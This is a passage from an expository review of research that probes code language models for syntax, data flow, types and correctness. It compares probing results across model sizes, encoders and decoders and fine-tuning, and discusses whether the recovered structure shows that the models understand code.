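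Ma and colleagues probed seven models on Java code, using the same non-linear classifiers for each. Four were older models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder) and three were larger ones (StarCoder with 15 billion parameters, CodeLlama with 7 billion and CodeT5+ with 770 million). The larger models had no clear advantage overall, and the older models did better when the task was to label each token with its syntactic role.

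In the larger models, the early layers were often the best ones to probe. Layers 4 and 5 were best for telling whether two nodes belong to the same small subtree, although StarCoder has 40 layers and CodeLlama has 32. Control flow, control dependence and data dependence were also easiest to recover from early layers, and StarCoder's scores fell sharply in the deep ones. But syntactic roles became easier to recover in deeper layers.

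Ma and colleagues suggest that the large models, being so capable at other tasks, have learned these structures but hold them in a form that is hard to observe. That may be right, but the probes can't support it, because no result could count against the idea if even a low score is taken to show that the structure is hidden.

### How far behind are the large models?

Anand and colleagues tested models of up to 3.7 billion parameters by clustering their hidden states. The table shows last-layer accuracy, averaged over the labels of each task. The distance and sibling tasks pair a keyword with an identifier, except in the "any token" column, where the keyword can be paired with any token.

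| Model | Parameters | Tree distance: identifiers | Tree distance: any token | Siblings | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| CodeT5 | 220 million | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| CodeT5+ | 220 million | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| CodeT5+ | 770 million | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| CodeT5+ | 2 billion | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.71 | – |
| CodeGen | 3.7 billion | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

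(The published data-flow figures for the 2-billion model are identical to those for the 770-million model, which looks like a copying error.)

CodeGen, the largest model, matches GraphCodeBERT on distances to identifiers, nearly matches it on siblings, and beats CodeT5 on data flow. It is far behind only on distances to tokens of any kind. The 2-billion-parameter CodeT5+ is behind on every measure shown. But Anand and colleagues list its decoder separately, so this clearest evidence against large models apparently comes from its encoder, which isn't especially large because it follows the design of a 350-million-parameter model.

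The choice of layer explains part of the remaining gap. On distances to any token, CodeGen rises from 0.57 in the last layer to 0.64 in the middle one, and the CodeT5+ encoder rises from 0.56 to 0.66. GraphCodeBERT still leads because it also does better in an earlier layer, reaching 0.76 in layer 5.

Comparing two sizes of the same model isolates the effect of size better than comparing different models. Troshin and Chirkova did this for CodeT5 (60 and 220 million parameters) and PLBART (140 and 400 million). The larger versions were better at tasks about variables. The probe's error in detecting an identifier swapped for another from the same snippet fell from 6.4% to 4.6% for CodeT5 and from 8.0% to 5.3% for PLBART. The larger versions did slightly worse on a token's position in the syntax tree, where the error rose from 1.2% to 1.3% for CodeT5 and from 1.1% to 1.4% for PLBART, but the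 smaller versions' errors were already so low that there was little room to improve.

Gorgone and Carcassi's type probes show no consistent benefit from size either, since SantaCoder handled misleading variable names better than the much larger CodeLlama-7B.

### Decoders can't see what comes next

StarCoder, CodeLlama and CodeGen are decoders, so a token's vector can't depend on anything after it. Some of the tests require exactly that. Compare these two lines:

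```python
if ready:
if ready == done:
```

In the syntax tree for `if ready:`, `ready` is two steps from `if`. If the condition instead begins with `ready ==`, the distance is three, because the comparison adds a node. When the preceding code is the same, a decoder gives `if` and `ready` the same vectors in both cases, because it computes them without using the later `==`. A probe that uses only these two vectors therefore can't get both distances right, however good the model is. The sibling task has the same problem, since `if` and `ready` are siblings only in `if ready:`. An encoder also uses the `==`, so its vectors can differ.

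Anand and colleagues don't report how many of their test pairs are of this kind, so it's unclear how much this limit lowers a decoder's scores. When they compared the middle layers of the 2-billion-parameter CodeT5+, the encoder scored 0.61 and the decoder 0.51 on distances to identifiers, but both scored about 0.80 on siblings.

Other comparisons within a single model mostly favour the encoder. On the swapped-identifier task, Troshin and Chirkova found errors of 4.6% for CodeT5's encoder and 17.6% for its decoder, and 8.0% and 11.2% for PLBART's. Ma and colleagues found that scores dropped sharply between the last encoder layer and the first decoder layer of CodeT5+ 770M, especially for relations that span several statements. They attribute the drop to the decoder's lack of access to later tokens.

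That can't be the whole explanation for these models, because their decoders also receive the encoder's output, which covers the entire input. Troshin and Chirkova suggest instead that an encoder's vectors are richer because they have to supply information to the decoder. A cleaner test would score a decoder only on relations that can be determined from the code up to the later of the two tokens, but none of these studies did that.

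### Do wider vectors make probing harder?

StarCoder's hidden states have 6,144 entries and CodeLlama's have 4,096, compared with 768 for CodeBERT. Ma and colleagues suggest that syntax is hard to pick out of such large vectors because they hold so much other information, but they didn't test this.

AST-Probe provides some indirect support. Its scores fell when Hernández López and colleagues used more than about 128 dimensions of the same hidden states, so irrelevant directions can hurt at least that kind of probe. A linear probe on pairs of tokens also has eight times as many weights to learn on StarCoder as on CodeBERT, usually from the same number of examples.

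Width affects the clustering method too. For distances to identifiers, which have five labels, Anand and colleagues found five clusters in CodeGen's last layer and seven in GraphCodeBERT's. By their criterion, CodeGen encodes these distances linearly and GraphCodeBERT doesn't. But CodeGen's vectors must have about 4,000 entries to fit 3.7 billion parameters into 16 layers. At that width, a flat boundary could separate the roughly 2,080 training points for each pair of labels even if the labels were random. CodeGen's five clusters may therefore be due to chance, and boundaries that arise by chance don't help classify new examples.

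Researchers could test this explanation by reducing every model's vectors to the same width, or by training the probe on more examples until the scores stop rising. If StarCoder then scored higher than CodeBERT, the earlier result would have been due to a limitation of the probe.

### Is the structure stored in different places?

A large model might also distribute its knowledge of code differently across its layers. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* examined this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using programs in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. Its probe for syntax-tree nodes was least accurate in the middle layers, around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen.

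The researchers also replaced the variable names in each function with random strings, checked that the function still passed its tests, and compared the averaged hidden states of the two versions. These states were most similar in layers 8 to 15 of Llama, and stayed very similar in layers 31 to 43 of Qwen. The states for functions that solve the same problem in different programming languages were also most similar, or nearly so, in these layers. The paper calls them "concept layers", where the model represents what a program does rather than how it is written.

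The dip in syntax accuracy falls inside both ranges, which fits this account. But the similarity scores lack a comparison with unrelated functions. A layer that made all programs look alike would score high on both similarity tests and low on syntax without representing any concepts.

In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 581 code snippets, each available in seven programming languages, and checked how often a snippet's vector was closer to its translation's than to any other snippet's. Just before the final layer, this was true about 90% of the time on average. Llama 3.1 8B did better than the older CodeLlama 7B for every pair of languages, even though CodeLlama had specialised in code. This is one of the few measures on which a newer model is clearly better. However, the translations use the same variable names,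 so a model could match many of them without representing the algorithm.

Both studies also looked for neurons, single units inside a layer, that respond to particular programming languages. Kargaran and colleagues covered 11 programming languages and English. Most of the language-specific neurons were in the bottom layers, but those exclusive to one programming language were mainly in the top layers, where the model prepares its output. In CodeLlama, switching off the neurons selected for a programming language had little specific effect, which suggests that its languages share most of their neurons. In Llama 3.1, the method worked for most languages but worked less well for Java and C#.

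*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* found that the same selection method, which looks at how often a neuron is active, gave erratic results. Switching off the supposed Java neurons of Llama-3.1-8B slightly improved its Java. The researchers therefore also measured how strongly each neuron affected the model's prediction error. The table shows the share of problems that Llama solved in at least one of three attempts, in percent, after they switched off the neurons selected in this way:

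| Neurons switched off | Number | Java | Python | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.39 | 46.34 | 34.76 |
| Java | 1,008 | 27.44 | 45.12 | 35.32 |
| Python | 4,656 | 36.58 | 7.93 | 26.83 |
| Go | 315 | 49.39 | 44.51 | 4.27 |

Switching off 315 random neurons lowered the Go score only to 32.93%, so the Go neurons do matter. The Java results also show that a search method can miss language-specific neurons that exist. However, neither study links its neurons to syntax trees, data flow or types. Without the 315 Go neurons, a model might fail at Go because it can no longer produce the language's keywords and conventions, even though its representation of program structure is intact.

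### Memorised code and the effect of fine-tuning

Anand and colleagues instead favour memorisation as an explanation for their results. Code is repetitive, larger models memorise more of their training data, and benchmarks may contain some of that data, so a large model could score well without representing the code's structure. They cite earlier work on memorisation but did not test this explanation themselves. Researchers could test it by measuring both probe scores and the quality of generated code on tasks created after the models were trained.

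A model's structure scores can also fall as its coding improves, even when its size stays the same. CodeRL is a large version of CodeT5 that was trained further with rewards based on whether its programs passed tests. It became much better at writing code, but its structure scores fell slightly. The next table compares CodeRL and two other specialised models with their general versions. The scores are again average accuracies in the last layer, and the two syntax tasks again use pairs of keywords and identifiers.

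| Model | Tree distance | Siblings | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large CodeT5 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| CodeRL | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| CodeT5 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| CodeT5, fine-tuned to summarise code | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| CodeT5+ 220M | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| CodeT5+ 220M, version for summaries and search | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The two versions of CodeT5+ 220M differ by 16 points on tree distance. That is more than the 12 points between the best and worst general models in the earlier table, whose sizes range from 125 million to 3.7 billion parameters. What a model is trained to do can therefore affect these scores more than its size. This also makes old and new models harder to compare, because they differ in training as well as size.

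Troshin and Chirkova found that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the task. They fine-tuned PLBART on five tasks and then repeated their probes. Probe performance fell almost not at all after training on Python-to-Java translation. It usually fell slightly more after training on writing code from a description or summarising code, and it fell most after training on the two classification tasks, finding duplicated code and predicting defects. Troshin and Chirkova suggest that the classifiers came to rely on superficial features. Another possibility is that answering yes or no requires a less detailed representation of every token than translation, which involves reproducing the whole program.

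They also trained the same network on each task without pre-training. These models usually scored much worse on the probes than the fine-tuned ones, and sometimes scored close to the simple baselines. So most of the recoverable structure came from pre-training, and fine-tuning removed some of it. Fine-tuning doesn't always remove structure, though. The transformer that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on type inference got better at representing relations between tokens close together in the tree.

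These results make the original puzzle less surprising. Training rewards a model only for its output, so the output can improve without the parser's tree becoming easier for a small classifier to recover from the model.

### Asking a model to write out the structure

Researchers can also ask a model for the tree directly. In *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, Su and McMillan (2025) asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini to write syntax trees, call graphs (which function calls which) and data-flow paths for Java and C/C++ code. They also fine-tuned two open models on these tasks, CodeLlama-13B and the 350-million-parameter Jam, though they used Jam only for Java and not for call graphs. They took the correct answers from standard tools.

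For syntax trees, the score is the similarity between the model's text and the tool's text. For the other two tasks, it is the number of connections that both graphs contain, divided by the number that appear in either. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The results for Java were these:

| Model | Syntax tree | Call graph | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no example | 0.45 | 0.121 | 0.005 |
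| GPT-4o mini, one example | 0.80 | 0.122 | 0.049 |
| Gemini, no example | 0.64 | 0.186 | 0.005 |
| Gemini, one example | 0.93 | 0.191 | 0.052 |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.910 | 0.54 |
| Jam, fine-tuned | 0.89 | – | 0.38 |

Su and McMillan conclude that language models are poor at static analysis, but their scores for syntax trees partly measure whether the model can write the required XML format. After seeing an example, GPT-4o mini produced text much closer to the correct answer, but outputs with parsing errors rose from 1,498 to 7,249, out of more than 8,600 methods. Fine-tuned CodeLlama had 8,282 such errors, which Su and McMillan attribute to its 512-token output limit.

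The call-graph scores depend on the tool's conventions. In one published example, the method `setAlignment` calls `prepareCell`, which calls `prepareRow`. GPT-4o mini listed both calls, but the second counted as an error because the tool's graph left it out. Every call the model listed in this example appears in the code, though it missed one. CodeLlama's 0.910 after fine-tuning may therefore be partly due to learning which calls the tool includes. Even so, it reproduced only 22% of the call graphs exactly.

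Su and McMillan also tested whether practice in static analysis makes a model better at programming. CodeLlama solved 2.4% of a set of difficult C/C++ problems at the first attempt. Prior training on data flow raised this to 4.8%, but training on syntax trees or call graphs lowered it to 1.8%. These rates are so low that a benefit would be hard to detect. Models fine-tuned to summarise, translate or write code were very bad at writing out trees and graphs. Su and McMillan take this as evidence that the models don't use static analysis when they program, but fine-tuning a model to produce one kind of output may just make it worse at producing others.

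Asking a model to write out a syntax tree can show more or less structure than probing its hidden states. A probe learns the labels from thousands of examples and only has to choose among them, so it can't make a formatting error. A model that writes a tree has to interpret the request, use the right notation and get hundreds of tokens right in a row. It could fail at this even if its hidden states contain the whole tree.

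A model could also write a correct tree that a probe fails to find. A decoder reads the entire program before it starts writing the tree, so it can use the `==` in `if ready == done:`. The probe reads the vector of `ready`, which the model computed before it reached the `==`. The model also does extra computation as it writes, working out the tree one piece at a time and referring back to what it has written. A correct answer shows that the model can derive the structure on request, but not that it does so whenever it reads or writes code.

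None of these studies tested the same question on the same programs by both probing and prompting a model. Ma and colleagues probed CodeLlama-7B, while Su and McMillan prompted a fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, and the two studies defined data flow differently.

### Which models have researchers probed?

Most structure probes have used models with fewer than a billion parameters, released between 2020 and 2023. The evidence on larger models comes mainly from SantaCoder, CodeGen, CodeLlama-7B, StarCoder, Llama-3.1-8B and a few Qwen models. The largest is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, released in 2024. Work published in 2026, such as the type probes of Gorgone and Carcassi, mostly addresses new questions about models of this generation.

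The strongest models of late 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have closed weights, so outside researchers can't read the hidden states that a probe needs. They can still prompt the models for a syntax tree, as Su and McMillan did with GPT-4o mini. But Su and McMillan used simple prompts and did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the low scores they found are weak evidence about current systems. There is no published evidence on whether a probe would recover more structure from today's best models than from CodeBERT.

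## Does recovered structure show that a model understands what code does?

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about whether code models understand code. Troshin and Chirkova concluded that they know basic properties of programs but lack a deeper semantic understanding. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, concluded that CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT do learn what code means. To get from a probe's score to a claim about understanding, an argument needs four premises:

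1. A probe can decode the structure from the model's hidden states.
2. The model worked the structure out, and the probe didn't.
3. The model uses the structure when it produces its output.
4. Using the structure in this way amounts to grasping what the program does.

Baselines test whether a probe's result reflects what the model learned, since even an untrained model's vectors contain the syntax tree in some form. The evidence is good for syntax, where trained models beat random layers by a wide margin. It is weaker for data flow, where most models scored about the same as name matching. Even a perfect result would not show that the model uses the structure, or that using it counts as understanding.

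### A model can hold information that it doesn't use

Suppose someone fine-tunes CodeBERT to tell Java from Python. Semicolons and braces would be enough to distinguish them in most cases, so the model wouldn't need data flow. A probe could probably still find traces of data-flow edges left over from pre-training. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) made the general point that a probe can recover a property that a language model doesn't need for its task.

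Testing for use requires changing the hidden states and watching the output. Elazar and colleagues (2021) introduced a method called amnesic probing, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes. It removes a property from the hidden states, lets the model continue, and measures how much worse the model does. If a linear probe reads the property along a direction $w$, the altered hidden state is

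$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w^{\top}h}{w^{\top}w}\,w.$$

With $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. Every altered vector has the same value along $w$, so the old probe gives the same output for all of them. A new probe might still recover the property along another direction, which the researchers would then have to remove too.

AST-Probe would lend itself to this test, because it reads the tree only from the syntactic subspace. An amnesic test would do the reverse, deleting the part of each hidden state that lies in this subspace and letting the model run on the rest:

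$$\tilde h = h - B^{\top}B\,h,$$

where $B$ is the probe's matrix. If CodeBERT then failed to predict masked brackets and keywords, the deleted part would matter to it.

Such a result would need to be compared with the effect of deleting a random subspace of the same size, because deleting any 128 of 768 dimensions may do damage. The syntactic subspace may also hold other information, such as which token is which, that the model would lose too. If the deletion had no effect, the result would still be ambiguous, because the model might keep a non-linear copy of the tree that the projection doesn't remove. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that amnesic probing assumes the property can be removed without removing anything else.

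Activation patching avoids deletion. It copies a hidden state from one input into the model's run on another input that differs in the property, and checks whether the output changes to match. For data flow, one could use these two programs:

```python
# program A        # program B
x = 3              x = 4
x = 7              y = 8
print(x)           print(x)
```

Program A prints 7 and program B prints 4. Suppose a researcher copies the hidden state of the last `x` from A into B and asks the model what B prints. If the answer changes to 8, the vector encodes a data-flow edge, namely that the value comes from line 2. If it changes to 7, the vector encodes the value itself. If it stays at 4, the model doesn't rely on that vector at that layer.

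Researchers have done such experiments on the grammar of human languages. In one reviewed in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to read from an older type of network whether a subject is singular or plural. They then used what the probe had found to adjust the network's activations, and the network got better at choosing the right verb form. The review describes experiments like this as preliminary evidence, which probing alone can't provide, that language models represent syntactic features.

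No published study appears to have removed the syntax tree or data-flow edges from a code model's hidden states and then tested its behaviour. The nearest experiments change something else:

- *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (2023) varied the input, for example by adding bugs or comments, and training settings such as the number of layers. It left the hidden states alone.
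- Lucchetti and Guha's steering vectors changed which types a model predicted, but didn't show where the model holds those types.
- *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) replaces the output of single attention heads and feed-forward blocks with their average, in models such as CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. It looks for the components that make a model write in the syntax of Rust, C# or PHP, which is a different matter from whether the model uses a program's tree.

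The claim that code models use the trees and edges that probes recover is therefore mostly untested.

### Ten layers between presence and use

*From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured both whether information is present in a model's hidden states and whether the model can use it, although for a program's result rather than its structure. Chen and colleagues generated 24,300 short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. At every layer, they tested whether a linear probe could predict the answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They also copied that hidden state into a run where the model saw the question but not the code, and let the remaining layers produce an answer.

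The probe usually succeeded at an earlier layer than the other test. When both eventually succeeded, the gap averaged 10.7 layers, or 38% of the model's depth. For much of the computation, then, a probe could recover the answer, but it was not yet in a form that the rest of the model could turn into output.

The gap matters most when the model fails. When programs went from one nested function call to three, the share that the model resolved correctly fell from 61.1% to 2.5%. The layer where the probe first found the answer stayed about the same, so looking only at that layer would not have revealed the drop.

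There are two reasons for caution. The study counts the first layer at which a probe picks the correct digit out of ten, so the probe has many chances to be right by luck. Chen and colleagues checked this by requiring two or three correct layers in a row, and their main findings held. The second test also removes the code, which later layers can normally attend to, so a hidden state that fails without the code might still be useful with it.

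Chen and colleagues also used patching to trace one difference in behaviour to its source. The model did better on programs with a loop than on programs that spell out the same steps. In matched pairs, they copied the output of two late feed-forward blocks from the run on the loop version into the run on the spelled-out version. This corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers, while copying from an unrelated program corrected none. The same procedure could test whether a model uses data-flow edges.

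### Can hidden states separate right programs from wrong ones?

Some researchers probe directly for a program's behaviour rather than its structure. Troshin and Chirkova collected 550 accepted and 384 wrong Python solutions to a problem from the programming site Codeforces, which amounts to checking whether every character in a string has an equal neighbour. They used a linear probe to predict whether a solution was correct from the average of the model's hidden states for that solution.

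The probe's error was 22.8% for CodeT5's encoder and 23.9% for PLBART's. Always answering "right" would give an error of 41%, so the vectors help. But a bag-of-words classifier, which only counts the subtokens in each program, did nearly as well, and so did BERT. These similar results are the main evidence for Troshin and Chirkova's conclusion that the models lack a deeper understanding.

The task is too small to support that conclusion. The scores come from about 700 test programs, so chance alone could move an error of 23% by roughly three points either way. Most of the differences between the models fall within that margin, which could also hide a modest lead over the baseline. The probe was also trained on vectors with 768 entries from only about 700 programs, so it could easily miss a weak signal.

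Using a single problem helps the baseline. If most solutions that call a certain library function happen to be right, the baseline can predict which solutions are right by counting that function's name. The test includes no new problems, where this wouldn't work.

More fundamentally, the input contains the solution but not the problem, and code that correctly solves one problem would be a wrong answer to another. Even if a model represented a program's behaviour perfectly, the probe would have to learn what this problem requires from a few hundred labels. Averaging the vectors makes that harder, since a wrong solution may differ from a right one in a single token.

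Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, avoid several of these problems. Their prompts include the task description, and they draw on two benchmarks, HumanEval with 164 problems and BigCodeBench with 1,140. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Their preferred method takes the average hidden state of correct programs and subtracts the average for incorrect ones:

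$$v = \bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-}.$$

A new program scores higher the further its hidden state points along $v$. The test is to pick the one correct program out of four candidates, so guessing gets 25%. The table shows the share of correct picks in percent, averaged over models and prompts:

| Programs used to compute the direction | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks from the same benchmark | 56.7 | 52.8 |
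| MBPP+, a third benchmark | 35.2 | 44.4 |
| Tasks written by a language model | 21.5 | 42.6 |
| Same benchmark, pairs differing in one inserted bug | 19.6 | 47.6 |

Hidden states carry a signal related to correctness (top row), and the best setting reached 77.4% on BigCodeBench. Much of that signal doesn't transfer to other sources of programs (next two rows). On BigCodeBench, a direction computed from machine-written tasks was no better than guessing.

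The bottom row reports an attempt to isolate correctness. Ribeiro and colleagues made small edits to correct solutions, such as replacing `+` with `-`, and kept the edits that made the program fail its tests, so each pair differed only in the bug. The resulting direction separated new pairs of this kind, scoring 83.3% on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval, but it did worse than chance at ranking BigCodeBench's ordinary candidates.

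Recognising a program with a planted bug and judging an independent attempt are therefore different abilities. Ribeiro and colleagues think the edited programs are too unlike the mistakes that language models make. The top row may also overstate how well the direction identifies correct code. The correct programs used to compute it were the benchmark's reference solutions, while the wrong ones came from language models, so the direction may partly separate reference solutions from generated code. That difference would disappear when both programs in a pair come from the same solution.

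### Comparing code with a description of its purpose

Naik, Patil and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Semantic Grounding in Language Models of Code with Representational Similarity Analysis*, tested whether programs that do similar things have similar vectors in CodeBERT, without training a classifier. They used BERT's encoding of the English text of the problem a program solves as a proxy for what the program does. Their test data had 255 problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution in six languages.

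The method builds one table with the dissimilarity of every pair of programs and another with the dissimilarity of every pair of descriptions. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two tables:

$$G_C[i,j] = 1 - \mathrm{sim}(C_i, C_j), \qquad G_S[i,j] = 1 - \mathrm{sim}(S_i, S_j), \qquad \mathrm{score} = \rho(G_C, G_S).$$

Here $C_i$ is CodeBERT's vector for program $i$ and $S_i$ is BERT's vector for its description.

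The score was low at every layer and in every language. Naik and colleagues concluded that pre-training leads CodeBERT to learn patterns of form instead of meaning. Fine-tuning on code search, where the model matches code to descriptions, raised the score even with little data. The highest scores came from the second-to-last layer.

Correct solutions scored higher than incorrect ones throughout, which Naik and colleagues count in CodeBERT's favour. But fine-tuning raised both scores by the same amount. The researchers suspect CodeBERT learned to match surface forms, because a wrong solution often differs from a right one by a single line.

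This is weak evidence for either side. The description gives the program's topic, and a wrong solution to a sorting problem is still about sorting. A model could represent behaviour in detail and still score low because BERT groups the descriptions by their vocabulary, or it could score high by recognising topics. Naik and colleagues found that adding the description to CodeBERT's input raised the scores, by as much as 500% in Java. This is to be expected, because the input then contains the text it is compared with.

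### What happens when names and symbols change meaning?

A program can give a familiar name a new meaning, and anything that follows the rules of the language has to respect that. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested this with Python's built-in functions. Normally `len` returns a length and `print` displays a value. After this first line, each does the other's job:

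```python
len, print = print, len

def show_size(items):
    len(print(items))
```

Miceli-Barone and colleagues took 1,000 functions from 559 GitHub repositories and swapped two built-ins in each. They then compared the probability each model assigned to the original body, which the swap had made incorrect, with the probability it assigned to the correct body, which looks wrong.

Every model, including several sizes of GPT-3, Meta's OPT and the code model CodeGen, preferred the incorrect body every time. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models tended to prefer the incorrect body more strongly. When chat models of the time had to choose between the two versions, Anthropic's Claude models were right in 10 to 18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in less than 4%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues concluded that language models rely on shortcuts, mostly associations between words, rather than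 on the meaning of the code.

A score of zero is weaker evidence against understanding than it seems. Suppose the swap statement raises the probability of the name `print` at one point in the code from 0.1% to 40%. The model has taken the swap into account, but if `len` gets the other 60%, it still fails. Measuring the same probabilities with and without the swap statement would show how much it changes the models' predictions. Language models also learn to predict what people write, and people almost never swap `len` and `print`.

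The chat results are harder to dismiss, since guessing would get 50%. Two later models did no better without step-by-step prompting. In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) found that GPT-4o mini was right 1.65% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano 2.80%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1 nano to 14.35% but made almost no difference to GPT-4o mini. Both are small, cheap models from 2024 and 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of their time or of today.

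A similar test does cover stronger models. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models a program in a small version of C, along with formal rules for how each construct behaves. The models had to work out the final value of every variable. In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of operators, so that `+` subtracted and `-` added. In another, unfamiliar symbols from the old Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators and keywords. These are the percentages of correct answers on 162 short programs, for one of the two styles of rules they tried:

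| Model | Normal rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, step by step | 78 | 2 | 38 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Most models did better with a symbol they had almost never seen than with a familiar one given a new meaning. They could match single rules with English descriptions almost perfectly, so the difficulty came from treating `+` as addition rather than from misreading the notation.

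Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, showed little of that habit on short programs. But on randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, its score fell from 69% with the normal rules to 26% with the swapped ones. So language models don't inevitably fail this kind of test, but the best model tested still had difficulty following unfamiliar rules through a long program.

Defenders can read these results as a lack of flexibility. They can argue that a model that adds when it sees `+` knows the real meaning of `+` in C, and that being unable to set this knowledge aside is different from not knowing what ordinary code does. Sceptics can reply that a program's meaning comes from the rules in force, and that a model which ignores those rules has learned an association that usually gives the same answer.

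Tests with misleading variable names avoid part of this disagreement, because renaming a variable doesn't change the rules of the language. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* found that current models generally did worse across several tasks as names became less informative or misleading. Their answers often shifted towards what the misleading names suggested. Changing the prompt or fine-tuning the models didn't remove the problem. Names can therefore override code structure in a model's answers, even when a probe might recover that structure from the model's hidden states.

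### The same behaviour in a different form

Ahmed and colleagues give the best evidence in favour of understanding in the older encoders. They rewrote Java code without changing what it does, hid one comparison operator, and asked the model to fill it in. A block swap exchanges the two branches of an if-statement, which means that the condition has to flip:

```java
if (user == null) { create(); } else { greet(user); }
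if (user != null) { greet(user); } else { create(); }
```

An operand swap exchanges the two sides of a comparison, so `a < b` becomes `b > a`. The model has to supply only the operator, and six are possible. Either `==` or `!=` would be valid syntax in both comparisons, so grammar alone doesn't determine the answer.

Ahmed and colleagues tested models on 1,425 block swaps and about 9,100 operand swaps. They used no probe, because these models were trained to fill in hidden tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Both" means the model got both the original and the rewritten version right.

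| Model | Block swap: original | Rewritten | Both | Operand swap: original | Rewritten | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 48.12 | 29.01 | 1.88 | 52.57 | 12.95 | 10.40 |
| CodeBERT | 84.64 | 63.65 | 59.04 | 93.47 | 87.97 | 86.83 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 87.97 | 68.34 | 65.19 | 95.32 | 92.14 | 90.66 |

(The CodeBERT here is a version that trained only on masked tokens.)

A model that ignored the branches and always chose the most likely operator would score zero under "both" for block swaps. RoBERTa, the English model, scores close to zero. GraphCodeBERT gets both versions right about two thirds of the time, so it must use the branches.

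A model can encode most of the recoverable syntax and still fail to match conditions to the right branches. In the AST-Probe study, RoBERTa's F1 for syntax trees in Python was 0.68, not far behind CodeBERT's 0.75. On block swaps, RoBERTa scored 1.88% and CodeBERT scored 59.04%. The two studies used different programming languages, but that is unlikely to explain such a large contrast.

Ahmed and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. Replacing the names of local variables with `var1`, `var2` and so on barely changed GraphCodeBERT's score for both versions of the block swap, from 65.19% to 64.64%. They also searched the training data for the exact conditions. Familiarity helps a lot but doesn't fully explain the results. GraphCodeBERT got both versions of a condition right in 84.98% of cases when both occurred in the training data, and in 53.11% when neither did.

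GraphCodeBERT's high scores on the operand-swap test mostly show that it can give the same answer twice. About 84% of the cases in the breakdown use `==` or `!=`, which stay the same when their operands are swapped. When the right answer after the swap was `>=`, the model got 10 of 88 cases right.

The block swaps have a similar weakness. When the condition compares sizes, swapping the branches turns `<` into `>=`. By the published counts, summed over the four size comparisons, GraphCodeBERT was right in 143 of 245 original conditions but only 56 of 245 rewritten ones. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it often got wrong whether the condition should include equality, answering `>` where `>=` was right. The two operators differ only when both sides are equal, and a model that understood the program's behaviour would have to get that case right.

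The good results on `==` and `!=` might also come from patterns in nearby text rather than an understanding of what the code does. In the example, `greet(user)` right after the condition is a strong hint for `!=`, because programmers rarely use an object just after finding that it is missing, and a model can learn that pairing. Nearby text can't be the only clue, though, since GraphCodeBERT's accuracy on rewritten code rose from 48% with ten tokens of context on each side to 68% with the complete function.

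Ahmed and colleagues also compared summary vectors from the last layer. They made two altered versions of each program. One swapped the branches and changed the operator to preserve the program's behavior, while the other only swapped the branches. The second version is closer to the original as text but behaves differently. In CodeBERT, its vector was nevertheless further from the original's, with an average distance of 0.0000251 compared with 0.0000180 for the equivalent version. Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the vectors reflect meaning. However, the faulty version also contains odd logic, such as greeting a user who doesn't exist. The vectors may encode that something looks unusual without encoding what the program would do. A comparison with programs that behave differently but look equally natural would help distinguish these explanations.

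### Does static semantics count as meaning?

Even if an experiment showed beyond doubt that a model computes data flow and types and uses them, we could disagree about whether it understands the program, because the answer depends on what we take a program's meaning to be.

One view is that static semantics is already part of a program's meaning. If no chain of dependencies leads from `price` to the output, changing `price` can't change what the program prints. If `count` is an integer, a class of errors can't occur. These facts describe the program's behaviour on every run, whereas predicting one output covers a single input. Compilers rely on such facts to rewrite programs without running them, and programmers rely on them to work out which parts of a program a change could affect.

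The opposing view is that a program's meaning is what happens when it runs. Thimmaiah and colleagues use the standard formal version of this idea, in which rules take a statement $s$ and the current values of the variables $\sigma$ to the next statement and the next values:

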